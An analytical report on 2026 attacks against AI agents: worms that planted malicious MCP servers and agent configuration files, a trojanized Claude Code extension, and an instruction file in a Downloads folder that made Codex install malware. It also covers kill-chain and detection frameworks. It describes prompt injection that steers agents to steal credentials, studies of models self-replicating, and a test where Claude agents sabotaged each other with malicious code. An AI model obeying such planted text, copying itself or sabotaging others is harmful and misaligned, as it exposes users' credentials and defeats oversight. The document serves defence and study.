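SANDWORM_MODE used the same cycle as the earlier Shai-Hulud worm but also attacked AI assistants. The security company Socket found it in February 2026 in at least 19 npm packages. Field Effect reports that the packages imitated popular developer utilities and AI coding tools, so a developer could install one by mistake. The worm then stole credentials and spread through compromised npm and GitHub accounts. According to SC Media, Socket could not tell whether Shai-Hulud's creators had made it or someone had copied them.

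The worm added a malicious MCP server, which supplied new tools, to the settings of AI assistants on the victim's computer. *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (Antipov, 2026) lists Claude Desktop, Cursor, Visual Studio Code and Windsurf as targets. The assistants treated the tools as ones the user trusted, but the tools contained hostile instructions for the model to collect credentials and pass them on without telling the user.

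The worm could already run code on the computer, so it didn't strictly need an AI assistant to read files, but using one helped hide its activity. After Socket published its findings, the security company CrowdStrike tested how well it could detect 14 of the worm's behaviours. Antipov reports that nine produced a noticeable signal, but only two detection rules were accurate enough to use for customer alerts. AI assistants and build systems also run commands, change files, handle credentials and upload code, so the worm's activity looked much like theirs.

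SANDWORM_MODE targeted AI tools and, SecurityWeek reports, also used a language model on the victim's computer to disguise its own code. On developers' computers, some of its functions waited 48 to 96 hours before starting, so a short test in a sandbox could miss them.

Accounts of the worm's most destructive feature differ. Antipov writes that it permanently overwrote the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out data. SecurityWeek, which quotes Socket's analysis, describes inactive code for wiping the user's home directory. SecurityWeek's account is more specific about the version Socket examined, and neither account identifies anyone who lost files.

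npm and GitHub removed the malicious packages and related infrastructure after Socket and others coordinated the disclosure. The number of packages is known, but the number of developers who installed them or lost credentials is not.

### Miasma and the seven configuration files

On 3 June 2026 another worm, Miasma, spread through npm and GitHub at the same time. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* counts 57 malicious npm packages in more than 286 versions. The worm also wrote itself into more than 120 GitHub repositories, including one belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It followed the same cycle as Shai-Hulud, and some of the places where it stored stolen data carried the older worm's name. A copycat could have added that name, so it is weak evidence of who was responsible.

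In the infected repositories, Miasma relied on configuration files that developer tools read automatically. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* identifies seven kinds, for three coding agents (Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor), the editor VS Code, and the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler. All the files launched the same malicious program, which searched the computer for credentials. Depending on the tool, commands in these files run when someone opens a folder, starts an agent session, installs packages or runs tests.

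Six of the seven files did not depend on a decision by a model. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, for example, the software around the model ran the malicious program when a session started. Only the Cursor file contained an instruction for the model, which could in principle have refused it.

In most cases, the tool asks the user once whether to trust an infected repository's folder before the program can run. SafeDep added this qualification in a later analysis, having first warned that opening the repository was enough. According to SafeDep, developers often accept the prompt without reading it. Even those who read it carefully might not realise that trusting a folder can allow its configuration files to run programs.

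The worm infected five repositories belonging to one maintainer within 49 seconds. He lost access to his GitHub account during the incident, and his wife published the warning for him.

GitHub's logs later showed that the worm had used an access token created on 17 January. The maintainer had replaced tokens and rebuilt both his laptops in May, but the January token still worked in June. GitHub can keep many tokens under one authorization for an app, and cancelling some leaves the others valid. SafeDep thinks an earlier compromised package probably stole the token, which would mean attackers could still get in after the maintainer seemed to have removed the infection.

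Many infected repositories stayed online after the warning. SafeDep had published a list of 123 on 5 June and checked them again six days later:

| Status on 11 June 2026 | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still infected | 86 | 70% |
| Cleaned and still online | 21 | 17% |
| Disabled, deleted or made private | 16 | 13% |

A new search found 37 more infected repositories, which by coincidence brought the number still infected back to 123. They belonged to 56 accounts. GitHub's code search covers only each repository's default branch, the version visitors normally see, so the real number was probably higher.

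Almost all the cleaned repositories belonged to projects with a security team or to people already involved in the response. Most of the others belonged to individual developers, students and small teams, although a Nigerian bank's website was also still infected. Some maintainers had cleaned the default branch but left the worm in other branches. For example, MeterSphere removed it from the default branch on 8 June, but three other branches still contained it on 11 June.

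The attackers probably had a credential with permission to change each infected repository, so the 56 accounts are a rough minimum for the number compromised. The number of other people who opened the repositories and lost credentials is unknown. SafeDep recommends reviewing agent and editor configuration files as carefully as executable code.

### The altered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, attackers put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the marketplace that Cursor runs for its code editor. The copies were available for about 11 hours. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, at most 5,000 users requested the affected versions and may have received one.

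The attack began when Fireworks, a company that handled model training and inference for Cursor, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The attackers used the key to copy records of coding-agent sessions. A small number of these records contained credentials, which gave the attackers access to some of Cursor's internal tools and, eventually, to the marketplace's cache of extensions. Cursor found that the records had exposed API credentials belonging to less than 0.01% of its customers.

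An extension on the Cursor marketplace looked like Anthropic's Claude Code extension and included its real code. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the added code tried to set up lasting remote access. The code also sent the attackers details about the computer, including the names of settings likely to hold passwords or keys. This first transmission did not include their values, but a successful remote login would have let the attackers look for them.

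That login could not work on most computers. According to Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the step needed administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most macOS and Windows machines, and the malicious code contained an error. Cursor and a cloud provider also took the attackers' server offline. As of The Hacker News's report on 30 October, no one had seen the attackers install further malware through the backdoor.

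Researchers at OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages, publicly disclosed the altered extension. Cursor's own monitoring had detected the wider intrusion. Cursor removed the extension, closed and rebuilt the marketplace, and replaced its internal credentials. The last attacker activity it reported was an attempt on 1 November, which it blocked.

The attack did not involve Claude itself or affect Anthropic's own release. The agent's popularity gave people a reason to install the extension, and automatic updates could install the altered version without the user choosing it. Uninstalling the extension might not have removed all the malware, because the added code could leave separate programs running.

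At most 5,000 people were exposed, but Cursor has not said how many computers ran the malicious code. It recommends that anyone with an affected machine change the credentials accessible from it, even if the machine shows no sign of a successful login.

### The instruction file aimed at Codex

*Markdown Is the New Executable*, published by the security company Forever Security on 22 October 2026, describes a clearer example of hostile text steering a model. A coding agent on one customer's computer followed an instruction file in the Downloads folder, written for OpenAI's Codex, and tried to install a malicious npm package. Forever Security's software blocked the installation before any code ran, and no harm or other targets are known.

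Nobody knew how the file had reached the computer. Forever Security showed that a website could have put it there without the user's approval, because a browser can save an ordinary text file automatically. This does not establish that the real file arrived that way, but the report's subtitle presents the explanation as fact, referring to attackers dropping agent instructions into Downloads folders from the web.

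The researchers tested the file on Codex to see how dangerous it was. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of attempts. Most trials used a harmless program in place of the malware, and the researchers ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine.

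They also wrote a different file for Claude Code, intended to obtain the user's login token. Claude followed it about half the time. The two rates don't compare the agents fairly, because the files and the harmful actions differed. Still, both agents could accept an instruction from a file the user had not written.

The attack worked only if the user started the agent in the folder containing the file. Codex also had to treat the folder as trusted, which it does once the user has worked there with Codex. About half of Forever Security's customers had someone running a coding agent in Downloads. Its customers may not be typical, and the company sells protection against this kind of attack.

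Forever Security overstates its case when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because agents are supposed to obey instruction files. An agent could ask for approval before following a new instruction file in a folder where websites can save files, even if the user had already trusted that folder. This would be less convenient for people who keep real projects in Downloads, but instruction files would still work elsewhere.

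The malicious package was part of a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. npm has removed the package, but a similar instruction file could name a malicious package that nobody has identified yet.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, by far the largest loss linked to an AI tool in these cases. The FBI reportedly attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Fadilpašić, 2026, *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*).

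*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers prepared for months and, besides the interview, used a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the AI tool helped them reach the computers of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets.

This shows that the tool contributed to the intrusion, but not that the attackers deceived a model. Someone with a stolen login could make ordinary requests to an internal assistant, which could answer them as it would for an employee. Hostile text or altered software could also have led to the same result. These possibilities need different defences, because a model trained to resist prompt injection might not recognise an intruder using a real employee's account.

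It is equally hard to judge how much of the damage the AI tool caused, because EconoTimes reports that a fake recruitment process and a tampered developer download also helped the attackers reach the engineers' computers.

Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). The exchange said that 98% of the affected token assets had been replenished by 31 October, though replenishing customers' assets does not mean recovering them from the thieves.

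### Hostile text on websites and Moltbook

Counting planted prompt injections can reveal attempts that never became reported incidents. Unit 42 has described twelve cases of prompt injection on live websites. In one, a scam page contained hidden text meant to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve the page. These cases show that people have tried prompt injection outside demonstrations, but not how often an agent read the text or obeyed it.

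Researchers at Norway's Simula Research Laboratory found hidden prompt injections in 506 Moltbook posts, 2.6% of those they sampled in early 2026. Agents on Moltbook routinely read posts by strangers, so hostile text there is more likely to reach an agent than text on an obscure website. But some of the posts may have been jokes or experiments, and researchers cannot tell from a post's wording alone whether it changed another agent's behaviour.

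Neither count can be used as an infection rate, because Unit 42's cases are selected examples and the Moltbook figure is a share of posts on one unusual site.

### Deceived models, altered software and misused files

The cases differ in what the attackers did to the AI system, which affects what could have stopped them.

| Case | Known exposure | Known harm | What happened to the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
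| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | Users of at least 19 packages | Number of victims unknown | The worm altered assistants' settings and used hostile text to deceive the model |
| Miasma, June 2026 | Users of 57 packages and more than 120 repositories | 56 accounts with infected repositories on 11 June; other victims unknown | The worm used configuration files, one of which tried to deceive a model |
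| Codex file, October 2026 | One customer's computer | None; security software blocked the attack | Hostile text deceived the model |
| Cursor marketplace, October 2026 | At most 5,000 users | Number of infected computers unknown | Attackers altered the extension |
| Binance, October 2026 | One exchange | About $6.3 billion stolen | Attackers used an internal AI tool; deception of a model is not established |

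Better resistance to prompt injection would have helped most in the Codex case. It could also have weakened SANDWORM_MODE's attack on assistants and blocked Miasma's Cursor file. It would have made no difference to the altered Claude Code extension or to the six Miasma files that ran commands without using a model.

Restricting credentials would have helped in more of these cases. Miasma could write only to repositories that its stolen tokens could access, and the attackers in the Cursor incident used credentials they found to move between systems. Narrower permissions and shorter-lived tokens would have limited what the attackers could do after an infection, though they would not have prevented every infection.

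### Whether agents have spread a worm to each other

Laboratory worms have spread by passing hostile text from one agent to another, but nobody has publicly confirmed a worm that spread this way in the wild. SANDWORM_MODE and Miasma were real worms, but they spread through ordinary malicious code that used stolen credentials to change packages and repositories.

Miasma came closest to using hostile text to spread between agents. If a developer opened an infected repository in Cursor and the model followed the instruction in the Cursor file to run the malicious program, the program could steal a token and place the same instruction in other repositories, where another developer's agent might read it. The text would have helped the infection spread, but conventional code would still have done the copying. SafeDep's reports do not identify any infection that began with the Cursor file, so it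 is unclear whether this ever happened.

Moltbook offers a more direct route, but Papadopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that attempts to spread self-copying text there had been very successful. A small outbreak in private messages could be harder to notice than Moltbook posts or Miasma, because outsiders can search public posts and repositories but not people's mailboxes.

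## How well established malware categories fit

Security teams already have names for the main types of malware and frameworks for describing how an attack unfolds. Applied to AI agents, these describe the harm fairly well but describe how the attacks work less well, because hostile text does nothing until a model acts on it.

### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain divides an attack into stages, and a defender may interrupt any of them. The defence company Lockheed Martin published the best-known version in 2011. In it, an attacker researches a target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, exploits a flaw, installs malware, sets up command and control (C2) and pursues the attack's goal.

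Brodt and colleagues also use seven stages, but not the same ones:

1. Initial access: hostile text enters the context window through prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something that its training or the developer's instructions forbid. Researchers call this jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the text makes the model look for useful files, tools and places to store instructions.
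4. Persistence: the compromise survives the end of the session.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends new orders.
6. Lateral movement: the compromise reaches other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets a result, such as stolen data or a payment.

Lockheed Martin's kill chain puts reconnaissance before the attacker gets in. Brodt and colleagues put it after entry because someone who plants text on a public web page may not know which assistant will read it. The text can instruct the model to find out what the application can do and choose the next step accordingly. Conventional intruders also explore a network once they are inside, so the two versions differ less than this ordering suggests. Most promptware skips reconnaissance because its author wrote it for one particular application.

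"Privilege escalation" also has an unusual meaning here, where it refers to jailbreaking the model. On an ordinary computer, it means gaining rights that an account did not have, such as administrator rights. A jailbreak changes what the model is willing to do but not the agent's permissions, so a jailbroken model still cannot open a mailbox that the agent has no access to. An attack may not need a jailbreak if it relies only on something the model would normally do, such as installing a package named in a vendor's documentation.

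Some conventional kill chains have a separate stage for evasion. Brodt and colleagues spread evasion across the other stages because the attacker may have to avoid a different observer at each one, such as a filter when the text enters and a user when the agent acts. A defender therefore can't expect to stop evasion at a single point.

Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip or merge stages of the chain, or carry them out at the same time, so blocking one stage may not stop an attack, even though the word "chain" suggests it would. A theft in the first session, for example, needs no persistence.

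### What the review of 36 cases found

Brodt and colleagues applied these stages to the 36 cases they catalogued.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Share with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 58% |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 71% |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 61% |

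The paper gives three different totals for attacks with four or more stages. The total is at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction, but the table and the entries for individual cases each add up to 22. The introduction's figure matches the number for 2025 and January 2026 alone.

The entries for individual cases also show how often each stage occurred:

| Stage | Cases out of 36 |
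|---|---|
| Initial access | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | 1 |
| Persistence | 17 |
| Command and control | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 11 |
| Actions on objective | 36 |

All 22 of the longer attacks included persistence, lateral movement or both, so the growth since 2023 mostly reflects attacks that lasted longer or spread further. It also reflects changes in the applications. ChatGPT, for example, had no long-term memory to attack in 2023.

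The rise from 58% to 71% could easily be due to chance, because the review includes only three cases from 2023 and few from the later periods. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, so the figures show what people have managed to do rather than what criminals usually do.

The two cases with C2 were ZombAI and Reprompt. The count is low partly because Brodt and colleagues include only control that works through the model. In attacks on Claude Computer Use and the coding agent Devin, the model installed a conventional implant, which then received the attacker's commands. At least four of the 36 cases therefore gave an attacker remote control of some kind.

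The number of stages in an attack is a poor guide to the harm it causes. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer $47,000. That attack had three stages, while the laboratory worm Morris II had five and caused no financial loss.

### Matching attacks on agents to types of malware

Brodt and colleagues classify promptware by its final effect, so an attack that steals data is an infostealer and one that watches the user is spyware. The same text can therefore be a different type of malware in a different application. A hostile calendar invitation could lead to covert surveillance if it reaches an assistant with access to video calls, or to the windows being opened if the assistant controls a smart home. Analysts can usually tell what a conventional malware program is for by examining it alone, although its behavior also depends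 on its surroundings.

The table applies the usual definitions to cases from earlier sections. NIST's list of types did not include spyware, which secretly monitors a user over time.

| Type | Agent case | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | AgentWorm, tested by Zhang and colleagues | It copied itself to new agents without a person's help | Each new agent had to accept the instructions, and some copies changed as models rewrote them |
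| Trojan | A malicious skill | It looks useful and hides a harmful purpose | The harmful part may be readable English with no program in it |
| Backdoor | ZombAI | The compromised assistant kept fetching the attacker's orders | The model could refuse or misunderstand an order |
| Bot | Agent Commander | One server controlled several agents | The demonstration did not use the agents to attack other machines |
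| Spyware | SpAIware | It kept sending the attacker the user's conversations | It saw what passed through ChatGPT, not everything on the computer |
| Infostealer | Reprompt | It secretly collected personal information | Copilot retrieved the information through its normal access, so no malicious program had to search the computer |

Definitions that require malware to be a program, such as NIST's, fit hostile text worst. The same text might appear harmlessly in an article about the attack. Whether it is malicious depends on where someone has placed it and which agent will read it.

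Another difference is that an agent may not follow the malware's instructions, so a category such as "backdoor" describes only what the attacker can attempt. Conventional malware often fails too, but usually for a reason that an analyst can reproduce, such as a missing file or the wrong operating system.

The agent's borrowed permissions are a smaller departure from ordinary malware, which also acts with the rights of the user who runs it. But an infostealer on a laptop typically has to find a password or session cookie to get into the user's online accounts, whereas an agent may already have access to the user's mail, calendar and code. The agent's actions may also be recorded as the user's in the provider's records.

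These difficulties do not arise for code-borne attacks. The altered Claude Code extension was a trojan, SesameOp was a backdoor and Miasma was a worm, all in the ordinary sense, even though each involved an AI product.

### Placing the attacks in MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP list

Security teams also use shared catalogues to describe attacks. MITRE maintains ATT&CK, which covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems. Both group techniques under tactics. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes a tactic as an attacker's goal and a technique as an action that serves it.

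MITRE has expanded ATLAS quickly to keep up with agents. Its *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in version 5.0.0, released in September 2025. According to the security company Akto, version 5.1.0, released two months later, had 16 tactics, about 84 techniques and 42 case studies. Version 5.4.0, from February 2026, added techniques for publishing poisoned agent tools and for escaping from an agent's environment to the host computer.

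The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025, according to the security company NeuralTrust. The list is for people who build and run agents, so most entries describe something that can go wrong in an application, whereas ATLAS describes what an attacker does. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* name most of the entries.

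| Behaviour | Closest ATLAS tactic or technique | Closest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text redirects an agent | LLM Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
| Someone distributes a malicious skill or tool | Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| Hostile text remains in memory | Persistence | Memory & Context Poisoning |
| An agent uses its access to steal data | Exfiltration | Tool Misuse & Exploitation; Identity & Privilege Abuse |
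| Malicious code reaches the host computer | Escape to Host | Unexpected Code Execution |
| An attacker sends new orders | Command and Control | None |
| Hostile text spreads to other agents | LLM Prompt Self-Replication | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication; Cascading Failures |

OWASP has no separate entry for C2, so a team that uses only its list could overlook how an attacker keeps control after the first compromise. The list covers human error better, with an entry on Human-Agent Trust Exploitation for cases where people approve a harmful action because they trust the agent. One incident may fall under several entries. The security company Straiker gives the example of a hijacked goal that leads to tool misuse and then to failures in other systems, which people miss because the agent's output sounds confident.

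Neither catalogue shows how common an attack is. Akto says every ATLAS technique traces back to a real event, but MITRE labels some techniques "feasible", meaning only that they have worked in research. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the OWASP list as based on real incidents, not theory, but a real incident shows only that something has happened at least once.

ATLAS also includes attacks that don't deceive a model. One is SesameOp, which the security company Zenity contributed as a case study and which inspired a technique called "AI Service API". The malware used OpenAI's service only to pass messages, so its inclusion in ATLAS does not make it promptware.

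### A new class of malware or a new interpreter

Brodt and colleagues argue that promptware is a new class of "malware execution mechanism". They mean that the way the attack runs is new, since they use the old names for most of the harm it does. They compare prompt injection with the injection of database queries, operating system commands and scripts. Unlike those attacks, prompt injection has unpredictable results and can be delivered in ordinary language, images or sound. They also think the name "prompt injection" leads people to look for a better input filter when the attack may already have progressed to persistence or spread.

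The alternative view is that these are known attacks that use a new interpreter, the part of a system that turns text into actions. One close precedent is the macro virus of the 1990s, which hid instructions in documents that Microsoft Word carried out with the user's permissions. Another is the Samy worm, which spread through the social network MySpace in 2005. Anyone who viewed an infected profile while logged in ran a script that copied the worm to their own profile. Like an infected email assistant, the victim's browser treated a stranger's content as instructions and acted through the victim's account. Brodt and colleagues themselves find that prompt injection shares important features with script injection.

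MITRE's work gives some support to both views. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes "new exploit execution paths" in systems built around AI. But according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version of ATT&CK added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to its general catalogue for business systems, so defenders will find some AI techniques listed alongside conventional attacks.

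The two views differ most on prevention. A website can remove scripts from a profile, and Microsoft can block macros in files from the internet without stopping people from reading the documents. An agent's operator can't block natural language, because the agent has to read it to work. Defenders therefore can't copy a complete fix from the older attacks, which is the best reason to treat promptware as a separate class.

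The distinction between promptware and conventional malware matters less once an attack has succeeded. A company whose customer records were stolen has to find out what was taken and whom to notify, whether the attacker used code or a prompt. The attacks on coding agents in 2026 also relied mainly on stolen credentials and ordinary code, so a defender who concentrated on promptware would have missed most of them.

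Not every prompt injection should be called malware. Two of the 36 cases in the review only changed an AI system's answer. That can mislead someone, but it resembles a deceptive web page more than a worm or a backdoor. The term "promptware" is most useful for text-based attacks that go on to use tools, persist or spread.

### Worms that use a model to attack computers

The promptware kill chain doesn't apply to malware steered by a model, because the AI is the attacker's tool, not the target. But "worm" can fit well, because some of this malware copies itself between computers as conventional worms do. The new feature of these worms is that they can devise a different attack for each machine. A conventional worm such as WannaCry, which spread worldwide in 2017, carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws it uses stops it.

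Researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions built such a worm and tested it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 seven-day runs, each without human help after it started. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The paper says the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm correctly identified.

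The worm also used published security advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public after its model was trained. Patching would still have blocked those routes, but organisations may have less time to do it. The worm ran an openly available model on the machines it had compromised, so no AI company could have cut off its access to the model by closing an account.

The researchers had seeded the network with common vulnerabilities, so the 62% figure does not predict how far the worm would spread through a well-maintained company network. The worm was also slow, taking about five days to infect half the machines, according to Gizmodo. However, Guan and colleagues deliberately did not design it to hide, and they withheld important details to make it harder to copy. An outside expert quoted in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* called the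 study a "wake-up call".

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into a vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of a model there. Success rates rose quickly, from 6% of attempts for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for the later Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 copied the weights of Qwen, an openly available model, so the result does not show that it could steal or copy its own weights. The small Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts, the same rate as GPT-5.4.

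In October 2026 Anthropic examined whether a worm of this kind could live on cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. GLM-5.2, which is larger, and stronger models completed the whole process in a simplified test.

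That test used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. According to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026), GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, and no other openly available model completed every step. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the target machines required no login and that the researchers had explicitly told the models to spread.

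The objection is fair when applied to the headline. The simplified test leaves out much of the difficulty of breaking into a protected device, although many real household devices have poor security. The test is better evidence that a strong model can set up copies of itself once it has access. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, assuming the models keep improving at their past rate. A worm built on such models might take days to double in number, and it would be hard to shut down because its copies would have no central point of control.

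### Agents that attacked each other without an attacker

Malware can also appear when nobody set out to create it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The researchers watched each run for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

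Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and planted malicious code that appeared to belong to a rival. Anthropic describes some of their code as self-replicating malware.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent first locked the others out. Agents that reached a truce often removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to settle the conflict. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours.

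The researchers created a conflict by giving three agents incompatible tasks on a shared machine. Malware categories describe the agents' programs reasonably well, since the agents installed them covertly to disrupt each other's work. The promptware kill chain does not fit, because each agent was trying to do what its user had asked and had received no hostile text for a prompt injection defence to block. The published examples show sabotage among the three agents, but no malware spreading to outsiders.

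## Why compromised agents are hard to detect, and what reveals them

Antivirus software traditionally recognises malware by its signature, a sequence of bytes or a file fingerprint that analysts took from an earlier sample. Signatures work because a copied program needs most of its original code to run. But an attacker can reword hostile text without changing its effect, because there are thousands of ways to ask an agent to forward a file.

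Brodt and colleagues describe promptware as polymorphic, meaning that it changes its form but keeps its function. A conventional program needs extra code to rewrite itself, but a language model rewords text as part of its normal work, as happened in AgentWorm's direct-message route.

### What pattern matching catches

Searching for stock phrases still stops unsophisticated attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that a set of fixed patterns caught 97.8% of the attacks in LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public prompt injection challenge. Most of those attacks contained direct commands to override the model's instructions, which the patterns were designed to match. On AgentHarm, a collection of agent tasks, the same patterns had a false-positive rate of 31.8%, because they matched ordinary combinations of action verbs and administrative nouns.

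Pattern matching also can't distinguish an attack from an article about attacks. In April 2026 Google reported that searching an archive of the public web for prompt injections had produced an "overwhelming number of false positive detections". Many came from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. According to SecurityWeek, Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to filter out the false positives.

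### Why unusual behaviour is hard to spot

Security software also looks for suspicious behaviour, such as an unfamiliar program reading a file of passwords. A hijacked agent is a familiar program that uses a legitimate login, and Zha and Wang found that their attacks stayed within the permissions the agents already had.

A compromised agent may also keep doing its job. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) cites attacks in which poisoned documents led agents to carry out hidden commands in the background while still answering users' questions correctly. A user who judged the agent by its answers would notice nothing wrong.

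Analysts often confirm suspected conventional malware by running it in a sandbox. This test is less conclusive for hostile text, because an agent may act differently each time it reads the same text. If a text works in 20% of attempts, five independent test runs will all fail to trigger it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The analyst may not be able to recreate the conditions of the attack either. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. It notes that agents combine tools, sub-agents and outside data as they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. The hostile text may also have been in the context window only briefly.

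Published attacks have evaded scanners and monitors, including some designed specifically for AI systems.

### The traces an attack leaves

Defenders can still collect several kinds of evidence. Each reveals some stages of an attack better than others, and each has innocent explanations.

| Evidence | Stage it can reveal | Harmless activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| A changed instruction file or memory | Persistence | A colleague edits the rules, or the agent saves a real preference |
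| A newly installed skill | Initial access or spread | The user wants a new feature |
| An unfamiliar outbound connection | Command and control, or data theft | The agent researches a new topic or installs an update |
| A message the user did not request | Spread to other agents | The agent sends a scheduled report or an automatic reply |
| A record linking an input to a later action | Initial access, and how it led to harm | The agent follows genuine instructions in documentation |

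Changes to instruction files are among the more useful signs of compromise because these files usually change much less often than memory. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenClaw loads them without an integrity check, so a separate program has to compare them with a saved copy. The comparison shows only that a file has changed, so a person still has to read the new text and find out who added it. Memory is harder to monitor this way because an agent may add to it in every session.

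A new skill that nobody remembers asking for is worth investigating. Its installation date also lets an investigator compare the agent's behaviour before and after.

Outbound connections are a noisy signal for an agent that browses the web, though controls on those connections leave a record of each blocked attempt. Canary tokens, which are unique markers that a defender puts in sensitive data, give a clearer warning of data theft. Software can raise an alarm when someone opens or sends the marked data. Brodt and colleagues point out that the alarm comes only after someone has accessed the data. An employee who shares the marked data for a legitimate reason will also trigger the alarm.

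Messages nobody asked for can reveal an infection even when the agent carries it without running its payload. In AgentWorm, infected agents attached the means of infection to ordinary replies in shared channels, where a human reader might have noticed it. Brodt and colleagues rate filters that look for copied text, like the one built for Morris II, as easy to install but hard to maintain, because attackers change how their copies look.

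### Connecting an action to its cause

A single event in an attack may look harmless, so the order of events matters. In a delayed attack of the kind Zha and Wang describe, an agent might save a note from a supplier's email on Monday, load the note on Thursday and then change the supplier's bank details. The change looks like routine administration unless a record connects it to the email.

Some of this record is available without access to the agent's internals. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a system that looks for abnormal behaviour in the order of an agent's tool calls and in each tool's inputs and outputs. It collects this data at a network gateway, which helps when a vendor keeps the agent's prompts and reasoning confidential. But tool calls alone may show that the agent sent a file without showing whether the user had asked for it.

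*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) shows how a fuller record could stop an attack. In a simulated security team of four agents, a phishing email contained instructions that would lead the team to approve its sender. Without monitoring, each agent trusted the previous one's work, and the team approved the sender, released the quarantined mail and reported the problem as solved. When the team was monitored, software flagged the change to the list of approved senders, and a second model traced it to the email. The monitor then blocked the change and isolated the agent responsible before any mail left quarantine.

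The second model examined only actions that looked risky, because most steps were routine and checking every one would be expensive. Detection therefore depends on which steps the software selects, since the second model can't catch an action it never examines. The scenario is an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the software would select correctly.

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording much more than most software does:

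- the full text in the agent's context window, including its reasoning
- every read from and write to memory, and the origin of outside data
- the tools the agent could use, the ones it did use, and the identity behind each call
- who delegated the task, and every message between agents

These records also need to be understandable. A log entry showing where an agent clicked on a web page is of little use unless it also shows what the click did, such as pressing "approve".

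A compromised agent might alter its own logs, so the authors want records that nobody can change without leaving a trace. The records also have to be kept long enough. The EU's AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, starting in December 2027 at the earliest, but someone who plants hostile text gradually may go unnoticed for longer than six months. The Act also doesn't specify that the logs must cover tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

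Keeping everything has its own risks, because detailed logs contain private data and sometimes credentials, as in the Cursor incident.

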